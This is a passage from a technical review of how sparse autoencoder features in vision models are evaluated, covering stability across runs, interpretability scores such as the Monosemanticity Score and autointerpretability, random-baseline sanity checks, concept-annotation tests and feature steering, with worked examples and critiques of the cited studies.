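summed over 500 images that the SAEs did not see in training. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. Removing nothing in place of the match would give an error of 1.

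Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second SAE with one whose atoms stayed random. So some image features recur across runs with the same effect on the model.

These shares may not apply to whole dictionaries because they cover only features active on at least 8 of the 500 images. The rarer features this excludes are probably the least stable. On the other hand, Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and more data might have raised agreement.

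Li also found a cheaper comparison that needs only the layer where the SAE sits. There, the error between the two contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the atoms, $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations across all image tokens, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. The error is zero only if all three are 1. Predicting that a pair passes when this error is at most 0.25 was wrong for no more than 1.3% of pairs in any setting, although Li added this rule after seeing the main results.

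The usual similarity threshold of 0.7 is lenient, because the formula gives two atoms at that threshold an error of 0.51 even with perfectly matching activations and the best possible relative strength. To reach 0.25, the product $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. The neighbouring atoms on the eight-atom circle have $c \approx 0.92$ but $\rho \approx 0.5$, so at equal strength their error is about 1.08, slightly worse than removing nothing. Studies of seed stability should therefore report $\rho$ alongside the similarity of the atoms. Calculating $\rho$ takes little extra computation, and for image models it also shows whether a heatmap from one run would look the same in another.

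Li wanted to check whether features that pass also keep their names, but object labels covered too few features to tell.

### Features shared between models

Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal SAEs in 2025 to find features that recur across different models, rather than across different seeds. A universal SAE encodes activations from any of several vision models into one shared code, then reconstructs all the models' activations from that code. The shared features included colours, textures, object parts and whole objects.

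These results suggest that vision models with different training have a lot in common. But as Li points out, the shared code aligns the concepts by construction. Joint training favours features that help reconstruct several models at once, so it may find common concepts at the expense of ones that a separate SAE would find in each model. Training a separate SAE on each model and checking which of the universal features reappear would show which concepts depend on the joint training.

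## Can feature quality be scored without labels?

A feature can recur in every training run and still respond to several unrelated things, so agreement between runs doesn't show that features are meaningful. Dictionaries are too large for people to judge every feature by eye. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier human study that covered 80 features in each of nine vision models, a small fraction of the features in such models. Researchers therefore rely on scores that can be computed for a whole dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) distinguishes structural scores, which carry over from language models unchanged, from functional scores, which researchers have to adapt to images.

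### Structural scores

Most papers report reconstruction first. If the rows of $A$ are activations with average $\bar A$, $Z$ contains their codes and $D$ the atoms, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert A - ZD\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A - \bar A\rVert_F^2}.$$

An SAE can reach an $R^2$ of 1 without separating any concepts. Suppose its dictionary has two atoms for each of the 768 axes of the activation space, one in each direction. These 1,536 atoms reconstruct every token exactly, but each feature is the positive or negative half of one of the model's polysemantic neurons.

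$R^2$ can also stay level while the features change a lot. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) trained TopK SAEs on whole-image embeddings, with an added penalty that shrinks the scores of features outside the top $k$. It then measured the share of each feature's activating images that belong to the feature's most common ImageNet class. For a ViT trained on labels, with $k = 32$, the penalty raised this share from 24% to 38% on average, while $R^2$ only moved from 0.776 to 0.780. Increasing $k$ to 128 without the penalty raised $R^2$ to 0.839 and cut the share to 6.5%. Class labels are an imperfect check, since a good feature for wheels fires on many classes, but they still show a large change in what the features respond to.

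Sparsity is the number of features active per token, or that number as a share of the dictionary. Sparse codes are easier to read, but the sparsest code isn't always the clearest. Suppose each picture combines one of ten animals, one of ten colours and one of ten backgrounds. An SAE with three active features per picture needs only 30 features in total, but if only one can be active, it needs 1,000, each mixing three concepts, such as "brown dog on grass".

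Fel and colleagues used three more structural scores in their work on archetypal SAEs. One is coherence, the largest overlap between any two atoms, which the quasi-orthogonality condition limits. Low coherence is meant to show that the atoms represent different things, but random directions also score low, even though they mean nothing. The score also depends on only one of the about 75 million pairs in a dictionary of 12,288 atoms, so a single duplicated atom raises it to 1.

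The out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how far the $m$ atoms $d_k$ are from real activations $a_j$:

$$\text{OOD} = 1 - \frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\max_j\cos(d_k, a_j).$$

The score is zero if every atom points in the same direction as a real activation. Fel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an atom built as a weighted average of activations scores at most 1 minus its largest weight, so an atom with 70% of its weight on one activation scores at most 0.3.

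A low OOD score isn't necessarily good, however. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, a typical activation is a sum of several concepts, and the atom for a single concept should differ from any such sum. For example, if every activation is an equal mixture of eight perpendicular concepts, each true concept has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt 8 \approx 0.35$ to the nearest activation. The correct dictionary then has an OOD score of 0.65, while a dictionary that copies activations scores 0.

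Connectivity is the share of feature pairs that are active together in at least one image. In the version that Chiaburu and colleagues use, it is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\lVert\tilde Z^\top\tilde Z\rVert_0,$$

where each row of $\tilde Z$ holds every feature's maximum activation in one image, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts nonzero entries. Fel and colleagues subtract this value from 1. It is unclear which direction is better. Chiaburu and colleagues write that high connectivity shows that concepts can combine in many ways, but their results table treats low values as better.

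The score also reaches its maximum too easily. If two unrelated features each fire in 5% of 5,794 images, they should fire together in about 14 images by chance, and a single shared image is enough for the pair to count. Adding images can only raise the score.

### The Monosemanticity Score

A functional score has to use the images that activate a feature. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the Monosemanticity Score (MS), which measures how similar those images are. An outside image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$. They rescale feature $k$'s activations to run from 0 to 1, giving $\tilde a^k_n$, and take a weighted average over all pairs of images:

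$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a^k_n\tilde a^k_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a^k_n\tilde a^k_m}.$$

Suppose a feature fires on only three images in a data set: two of parrots, with strengths 1 and 0.8, and one of a ruler, with strength 0.2.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| both parrots | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| first parrot and ruler | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| second parrot and ruler | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
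| Total | 1.16 | | 0.756 |

The score is $0.756/1.16 \approx 0.65$. If the ruler activated the feature at full strength, the score would fall to 0.35.

To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two features and asked which set had images that looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 pairs of features, and the majority of three answers decided each pair. People chose the feature with the higher score 82.8% of the time. Their agreement with the score rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

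This is good evidence that the score tracks how similar the images look to people, but 82.8% is too high an estimate of agreement in ordinary use. The study deliberately covered small and large score differences about equally, while most features in a real dictionary have similar scores. In one of the study's SAEs for CLIP, scores had a standard deviation of 0.19, so two random features would typically differ by about 0.2. At the reported agreement rates, people would agree with the score on roughly 70% of such pairs.

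The score also favours narrow features. A feature that responds to fur on dogs, bears and coats will score lower than one for a single breed of dog, though each may represent a single concept. A very rare feature can score close to 1 if it fires on just two nearly identical photographs. This may be why the best feature scored 1.00 at every layer in the widest SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained.

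The monosemanticity score, like class purity, tends to fall as reconstruction improves. In the Matryoshka SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP, increasing the number of active features from 1 to 50 raised $R^2$ from 31.3% to 74.9% but lowered the mean score from 0.37 to 0.07. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), the DINOv3 setting with the highest monosemanticity ranked only 11th for how well it preserved performance.

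### Removing the outside encoder

The score depends heavily on the outside encoder. An earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that the same raw CLIP neurons averaged 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. CLIP's vectors are quite similar even for unrelated images, which raises the score. This property, called anisotropy, resembles the shared offset that distorts comparisons between atoms.

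The ranking of features is more robust than their absolute scores. In the human study, scores based on CLIP agreed with people about as often as those based on DINOv2. Most of the shift in absolute scores would be removed by applying the chance correction used for agreement between dictionaries, with the average similarity of random image pairs as the chance level.

Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, instead drop the outside encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled similarity by counting the features that two objects share. It describes each image by the set of SAE features that fire above their training average. For every pair of images that activate a given feature, it divides the number of shared features by the number active in either image:

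$$\frac{|B_n\cap B_m|}{|B_n\cup B_m|}.$$

The feature's score is the average similarity over these pairs, estimated from at most 1,000 of them. If the two parrots each activate four features and share three, their similarity is $3/5 = 0.6$. If the ruler also activates four and shares only the scored feature with each parrot, its similarity to each is $1/7 \approx 0.14$, and the feature's score is about 0.30.

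Filus and Pokuciński compared MS and TMS on SAEs for DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, which, like CLIP, was trained on images and text. The average similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP, and MS rose in the same order when each model served as the encoder. TMS differed less between models. The two scores ranked DINOv3's features similarly, with a correlation above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings, but for CLIP the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

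They also tested whether SAEs with higher scores allow more effective interventions. For each SAE, they trained a linear classifier on the codes, removed the features most important for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. With four features removed, the correlation between an SAE's mean score and the drop in accuracy in CLIP was 0.86 for TMS and 0.65 for MS. In BLIP2, the correlation was higher for MS (0.75) than for TMS (0.62), and in DINOv3 the two correlations were nearly equal.

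Anisotropy alone doesn't explain the CLIP result. All 18 SAEs for CLIP used the same encoder, and adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Sparsity could also account for much of the correlation with both scores, since removing one of ten active features in an image should do more damage than removing one of 64.

Sparse codes also raise TMS automatically, because the scored feature is always part of the overlap. Two images that share only this feature get a similarity of $1/19 \approx 0.05$ if each activates ten features, but only $1/127 \approx 0.008$ if each activates 64. Leaving the scored feature out of the count would remove this advantage. TMS does not need an outside encoder, but its results depend on the rest of the dictionary. It also has the same bias against concepts that appear in many settings, such as "red".

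### Autointerpretability for images

The caption-based check that Chiaburu and colleagues use is called the autointerpretability score (AIS). They adapted it from language models, where text already comes in words that another model can read. For images, the steps are:

1. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each cell.
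2. Average the feature's activations within each cell and find the ten images with the highest average activation.
3. Give Gemma, a language model, the captions and activations for five of these images, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give Gemma this explanation and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 cells.
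5. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

The SAE's score is the average over 200 features. In one setting, the score was 0.35 with the correct captions and −0.01 with shuffled ones, so the predictions depend on the content of the captions.

Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the task to people, using one feature for branches and one for water. Participants saw the images themselves, with activations reduced to low, medium or high. Of the 21 participants, 16 gave usable explanations. On the same three-level scale, Gemma scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

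Across 14 test images, Gemma's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The score was undefined for six other images because they had no activation. The result suggests that images that are easy for people to predict are also easy for Gemma. It doesn't show that the score ranks features as people would, because the study had only two features and both had a clear meaning.

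A high score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right either. In one printed example from bird photographs, Gemma concluded that a feature responds to green vegetation, and this explanation scored 0.76. But the feature's activation was 6 on both a leaf and a cell of blue and white sky, 5 on a patch of grass, and 3 on cells showing feathers. "Background behind the bird" would fit these values better.

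The choice of test images makes such mistakes hard to detect. Suppose a feature fires on half the cells in its top images and nowhere in the random ones. Predicting "on" for every cell of the top images and "off" for all the others gives a correlation of 0.58 with the truth, although the prediction contains no information about where in an image the feature fires. Calculating the correlation within each image, as in the human survey, would avoid this.

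Low scores are also ambiguous, because LLaVA's caption may omit the detail that matters, Gemma's guess may be poor, or the feature may have no clear meaning. The most common words in Gemma's explanations were generic, which suggests that captions lose a lot of information.

The 200 features make up 1.6% of the dictionary and have the highest average activation among features that fire in more than 320 cells. The autointerpretability score therefore describes the strongest features and gives little information about rare ones. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that high-energy features like these are the most stable across runs.

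### Do the scores agree?

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the scores across 27 configurations: three types of SAE, three image models (DINOv2, a label-trained ViT and SigLIP) and three data sets. The SAEs were an L1 SAE, a TopK SAE and one based on matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats. Each dictionary had 12,288 atoms. The table gives the range for each type of SAE.

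| | L1 | TopK | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per patch | about 6,100 | about 2,400 | 100 |
| $R^2$ | 0.93–0.99 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.89–0.99 |
| Coherence | 0.21–0.31 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.84–0.99 |
| OOD score | 0.77–0.87 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.59–0.76 |
| Mean MS | 0.003–0.106 | 0.002–0.058 | 0.0004–0.015 |
| Mean AIS | 0.15–0.35 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.28–0.43 |

Only three pairs of scores had an absolute correlation above 0.6. Denser codes went with higher OOD scores, as Chiaburu and colleagues expected. Contrary to their expectations, sparser codes went with higher coherence, and higher OOD scores went with lower coherence. MS and AIS didn't correlate strongly with any other score or with each other. Their correlation is about −0.3 when calculated from the averages for the 27 configurations. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single label-free score can verify that features are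 interpretable.

The clearest support for this is the contrast between $R^2$, which was always at least 0.89, and AIS, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The correlations are weaker evidence than one might expect from 27 configurations. Sparsity takes essentially three values, one per type of SAE, so any correlation with it compares just three groups. Connectivity was 1.0000 in 23 of the 27 configurations, so it has almost no variation to correlate with other measures.

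The L1 and TopK SAEs are also hardly sparse. Thousands of their features are active on each patch, so their results may not apply to an SAE with 8 or 32 active features. The L1 dictionaries may have changed little in training. Their coherence, which is the similarity of the two most similar atoms, was identical to four decimal places on all three data sets, at 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for the other two models. Random dictionaries of the same size would have coherences of about 0.3 and 0.2. The simplest explanation is that the most similar pair never moved from its random start and no other pair became more similar.

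The most serious problem is that Chiaburu and colleagues' formula for MS divides by the number of image pairs instead of the sum of the weights, as does the formula in the earlier version of Pach and colleagues' paper. This would give the parrot feature a score of 0.0000015 instead of 0.65 in a data set of 1,000 images, because the feature does not activate on the other 997. Pach and colleagues must have divided by the sum of the weights to get the scores they report, since otherwise a feature could reach 1.00 only by activating at full strength on every image.

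Under the other formula, the score largely measures how often and how strongly features fire. For every image model and data set, the L1 SAE scored highest and the matching-pursuit SAE lowest, and ranking the SAEs by density gives the same order. Chiaburu and colleagues also used different outside encoders for different image models. Features of the ViT, scored with SigLIP, always ranked highest, and those of SigLIP, scored with DINOv2, always ranked lowest.

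The study therefore doesn't show whether the Monosemanticity Score, as Pach and colleagues now define it, agrees with autointerpretability. The low scores that Chiaburu and colleagues report, and link to training on patches instead of whole images, also can't be compared with the range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in the original work. Recalculating the scores with the weighted formula and one fixed encoder would resolve both problems without training new SAEs.

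### Which scores could detect spatial structure?

The shuffling argument about the SAE's loss also applies to these scores. If a score never changes when all features' values are shuffled across patches in the same way, it contains no information about where in the image features fire.

| Score | What it uses | Could it change? |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ and sparsity | each patch separately | no |
| Coherence | atoms only | no |
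| OOD score | atoms and individual patch activations | no |
| Connectivity | maximum over patches | no |
| MS | one activation per image | no |
| TMS | one code per image | no |
| AIS | averages over a 4 by 4 grid | yes, coarsely |

For $R^2$, this assumes that the original activations move together with their codes. Pach and colleagues calculated MS mostly on class-token SAEs, which have no map. Chiaburu and colleagues trained on patches but kept only the maximum per image for MS and connectivity, so a dog feature and a sky feature count as connected even if they never fire on the same patch. Filus and Pokuciński used class tokens for CLIP and BLIP2 and an average over the whole image for DINOv3.

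AIS is the exception because each caption stays with its cell. But in a 16 by 16 map, each cell averages 16 patches. A feature that fires at full strength on every second patch gets the same average as one that fires at half strength on all of them, so the score can't distinguish a fragmented map from a solid one. A row of four cells can also represent at most two cycles of map frequency, compared with eight for a row of 16 patches. And because Gemma predicts from captions, the score measures whether a feature fires on the right kind of content, not whether its map forms a coherent region.

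Features whose location and meaning differ cause another problem. An Elsewhere feature for rabbits could get a high MS because its images all contain rabbits, and also a high AIS with an explanation that mentions only grass. Both scores would then be high, but for incompatible reasons.

Region coherence and normalized F1 do depend on location, but they need segmentation masks. Map frequency and the Contextual Dependency Score need no labels, but they measure how a feature's map varies or moves, not what the feature means. Calculating MS on crops around the patches where a feature fires could combine location and meaning. The different scenes in which dogs and coats appear would then no longer lower a fur feature's score, but an Elsewhere feature would look even more like a grass detector.

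## Do features pass tests against random baselines and known concepts?

A score means little unless we know what an SAE that had learned nothing would get. Suppose 10% of a set of bird photographs show a striped belly. A feature that fires on every photograph has an F1 of $2 \times 0.1/1.1 \approx 0.18$ for "striped belly", so a feature with an F1 of 0.2 is barely better than one that fires on everything. Researchers call this kind of baseline a null model, meaning an SAE that can't have learned what the score is supposed to detect.

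### Freezing part of an SAE at random values

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three null models for language-model SAEs:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
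- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the atoms.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with an average of 160 active features per token. Probing trains a classifier on the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps feature values between tokens such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's output about which country Paris is in, but not its output about which language people speak there.

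| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a fourth test, a language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most strongly, and a second model used the description to predict which other texts activate it. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

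Their summary that the baselines "match" full training is too strong, because it takes the best frozen version for each test, and no single version matched the trained SAE on all four. In 30 comparisons across two types of SAE and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing, even with only three seeds. In two of the three layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on causal editing. The score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone, so an edit that did nothing should get about 0.5. A near-tie in those layers therefore shows mainly that neither version edits well.

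### How random are the frozen versions?

The soft-frozen decoder can learn more than its name suggests. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its start $r$ can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, and training can set $u$ to any direction perpendicular to $r$. The atom can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any concept, while the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09 in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen atom has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given concept, but an atom at 0.6 still carries a lot of information about the concept.

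Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each feature fires. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when features fire, so the frozen encoder is the proper null model for these two tests. It did clearly worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability, and its probing accuracy was 0.138 above chance, compared with 0.221 for the trained SAE. Random encoder directions still do surprisingly well. With tens of thousands to choose from, some will separate any two groups of texts by luck.

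One could also object that SAEs represent concepts with groups of features, as they seem to do for continuous concepts. Korznikov and colleagues address this with a probe that uses five features instead of one. Its accuracy was 3.0% to 7.9% lower, in relative terms, with the best frozen version than with full training. This only partly answers the objection, since five individually chosen features may not form the group that represents a concept.

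Their experiment with artificial data supports the warning about reconstruction more directly. They created 3,200 true features in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active at a time on average. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all among the most common. The test is harsh, with one active feature for every five dimensions, compared with one for every 96 in the DINOv2 SAE in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. But TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, so recovery is possible even at this density.

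For image models, Korznikov and colleagues compared the images that activate features in trained and randomly initialized SAEs, using four layers of CLIP. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They calculated no scores, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the language-model results also hold for image models.

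### Matching features to annotated concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Jonas Klotz and colleagues test image SAEs against an untrained SAE and human-labelled concepts. They use CUB, which has bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes such as "has breast pattern: striped", and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. Their SAEs take the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2 as input and have 128 to 4,096 features.

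They first reduce every activation to on or off. For each attribute, they could then pick the feature with the highest F1, but an SAE may split "striped belly" between several features. They therefore build a small group with a greedy procedure:

1. Choose the feature that best fits the images with the attribute.
2. Remove the images it covers from the target.
3. Choose the feature that best fits what is left, and count the group as on if any member is on.
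4. Stop when another feature no longer improves the group's F1, or when the group has three members.

To choose features, they recommend a variant of F1 that penalizes false alarms more than misses:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,TP}{1.25\,TP + 0.25\,FN + FP}.$$

Suppose photographs 1 to 6 out of ten show striped bellies. Feature A fires on 1 to 4, B on 1 to 8, and C on 5 and 6. B has a higher F1 than A (0.86 versus 0.80), so a search using F1 picks B and stops, because B covers all six targets, but it also includes two false alarms. A has a higher $F_{0.5}$ than B (0.91 versus 0.79), so a search using $F_{0.5}$ picks A, then adds C to cover the remaining two photographs, and the group reaches an F1 of 1.

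The matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. An untrained SAE's score rises steadily with dictionary size, because a larger dictionary contains more accidental matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. After this correction, groups of features consistently scored higher than single features, but every SAE scored well below a linear probe trained with the labels. The class token contains a lot of attribute information that the features don't separate.

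### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match an attribute for the wrong reason. For one feature that matched "sports ball" in COCO, the strongest images were four tennis scenes, one with no visible ball. To separate a concept from its usual surroundings, Klotz and colleagues used the image generator Flux2 to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. Their synCUB set has 2,933 pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes, and their synCOCO set has 2,534 pairs in which one kind of object disappears from a scene.

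The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) measures whether the matched features respond. For a group of features $I$, with $z$ and $\hat z$ as the on/off codes before and after the edit, the response is

$$\delta = \max_{i\in I}\hat z_i - \max_{i\in I} z_i.$$

The group's response is 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. The TAPAScore is the average response for added attributes minus the average response for removed ones.

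In an example pair, a bird's belly changes from solid to striped. Before the edit, a feature matched to "solid" is on and all three matched to "striped" are off. Afterwards, one "striped" feature is on and all the "solid" features are off. This gives $\delta_{\text{add}} = 1$ and $\delta_{\text{rem}} = -1$, so the pair contributes the maximum of 2. If a second "solid" feature had stayed on, $\delta_{\text{rem}}$ would be 0 and the pair would contribute 1. synCOCO edits never add anything, so the maximum there is 1, and scores from the two sets aren't comparable.

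TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations on both datasets, and the matching score also fell clearly. The Monosemanticity Score hardly changed, and a measure of how well the codes preserve each image's nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. The result is weaker evidence against the Monosemanticity Score than it seems, because Klotz and colleagues averaged the score over whole dictionaries, while Pach and colleagues designed it for single features. Also, every image in CUB shows a bird, so even a random set of images looks fairly consistent.

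An untrained TopK SAE produces nearly the same codes as one with a frozen encoder, so this check covers one of the three null models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The other two null models train their encoders and would be harder to beat. Computing TAPAScore for them would show how strict a test the score is.

The edits are imperfect. In a blind recheck of 150 synCUB pairs that had passed an automatic filter, reviewers rejected 10.7%. Feature groups for attributes that should have stayed the same also switched on or off 21% of the time in synCUB and 12% in synCOCO. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, but in synCUB about one in five unrelated groups changes when a single attribute of a bird does. Some of these changes are legitimate, since "yellow head" and "yellow throat" may share a feature for yellow. Unrelated changes in both directions tend to cancel in the average,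 so they probably don't inflate TAPAScore much.

### Do larger dictionaries help?

For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for CUB, the corrected matching score rose with SAE size up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved with size for every type of SAE and levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that, TAPAScore declined for TopK, BatchTopK and, at the largest size, JumpReLU. Across configurations, the two scores were positively correlated on synCUB but almost uncorrelated on synCOCO when features were matched in groups.

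Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the decline was milder for DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2 responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and two types of SAE reconstructed its test images worse as their dictionaries grew, which suggests overfitting. Overfitting is less likely to explain the decline on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving. A limit found with these datasets may not apply to a dictionary of 32,000 features trained on over a million images.

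### Collages with known contents

Fel and colleagues tested archetypal SAEs on images whose contents they had chosen themselves. They made twelve sets of 2,000 collages, each showing four objects, such as gems, from a list of 9 to 20. They gave each SAE one pooled activation per collage and exactly as many atoms as there were objects. For each object $j$, the score is the accuracy of the best single feature with the best threshold:

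$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\,i}\ P\big((z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big),$$

where $y_j$ records whether the object is present. On DINOv2, TopK reached 0.81, the strict archetypal SAE 0.95 and the relaxed one 0.94.

Always answering "absent" gives a baseline for these figures. If the four objects in a collage are different, each object on the list appears in 4 out of $c$ collages on average, where $c$ is the length of the list. The baseline accuracy is then 0.56 for a list of 9 and 0.80 for a list of 20, and would average about 0.71 if list lengths were spread evenly over that range. TopK is therefore roughly a third of the way from this baseline to a perfect score, and the archetypal SAEs are about four fifths of the way.

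That is a large advantage, and it doesn't depend on comparing atoms between runs, which was the problem with the stability results. But part of it may again come from the archetypal SAE's starting point. Training a plain SAE from the same centroids would show how much of the gain comes from the constraint. Real dictionaries also have far more atoms than this test allows, and nobody knows the right number in advance.

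### Do features follow the WordNet hierarchy?

ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts in which "corgi" comes under "dog". Olson and colleagues used it to look for features that represent broader categories. For a feature that activates on a set of classes $C$, they find the smallest WordNet category $h$ that contains them all. Ontological coverage is the share of that category's ImageNet classes on which the feature activates:

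$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|},$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of ImageNet classes under $h$. A feature that activates on four of the five classes in a category scores 0.8. If it also activates on one unrelated class, the smallest shared category might contain all 1,000 classes, and the score would fall to 0.005. A feature for a single class automatically scores 1, so Olson and colleagues also report how far the classes lie below the shared category.

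SAEs trained on the class token in all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model produced 491,520 features. Of these, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original dimensions. In layer 36, 90 features each perfectly covered a category made up of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

SAEs find some categories that random directions almost never match. The comparison would be fairer if the random vectors fired as rarely as the features, because a vector that responds to hundreds of classes is unlikely to match a small category. Also, only about one SAE feature in a thousand matches a category. The rest may still be meaningful, because WordNet groups things by what they are, and a good feature for stripes would activate on zebras, tigers and some textiles, which don't form a WordNet category.

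### Editing a feature and checking the output

The tests so far change or label the image. Stevens and colleagues instead change a feature's value in each patch token. Because they add back the reconstruction error, the edit just moves the token along the feature's atom:

$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i.$$

A classifier using CLIP's features labelled a photograph as a blue jay. Selecting the bird's wing turned up a feature for blue feathers, and suppressing that feature changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In DINOv2, suppressing a sand feature in every patch of a beach scene made a segmentation probe label the sand as "earth, ground" or "water" and left the other regions mostly unchanged.

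Both results are what the features' names predict, and they show that the features affect the output, which a match with a label does not. Stevens and colleagues also take the unchanged regions as a sign that features are functionally independent. However, if suppressing a feature means setting it to zero, the lack of change in those regions is almost automatic, because the formula leaves a token untouched wherever the feature was already off, and only one layer of attention follows the edit.

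The main evidence is selected examples, with no baseline for comparison. A suitable baseline would move the same patches the same distance in a random direction, or suppress another feature that is equally strong in those patches. If the sand label remained after those edits, the case for the sand feature would be much stronger.

### Explaining a feature by steering

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used feature edits to name features. They gave a vision-language model a blank white image, added one feature's atom to every patch token in a middle layer of the image encoder, and asked the model to describe the image. The usual method instead shows the model the five images that activate the feature most strongly. The researchers also tried combining the two methods.

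One way to test an explanation of a feature is to generate images from it and check whether the feature fires more strongly on them than on random photographs. The table gives the probability that it does for a randomly chosen generated image and photograph, where chance is 0.5. For the methods that use the images on which the feature fires most strongly, a heatmap marked where it fired.

| Explanation method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
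|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Strongest images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone was the weakest method, but it did much better than controls that added a random vector of the same length or another feature's atom. So the atom itself carries information about what the feature means. Explanations also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, so a poor explanation may be due to the language model rather than the feature.

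Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features where steering most outperformed the usual method at predicting where the feature fires. For more than 40% of these, the usual method with heatmaps described a background feature as an animal. Hiding every patch where the feature was off reduced this to 6% to 8%, so it is a simple way to avoid most of these errors.

Some of them may not be errors, however. The Elsewhere features in DINOv2 fire on the background but depend on the animal, so "animal" is arguably the better answer for them. Steering can't resolve these cases because it shows how an atom affects the rest of the model, not what in a photograph activates it. Steering also adds the atom everywhere, which removes any information about location.

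### What if the model's concepts have no names?

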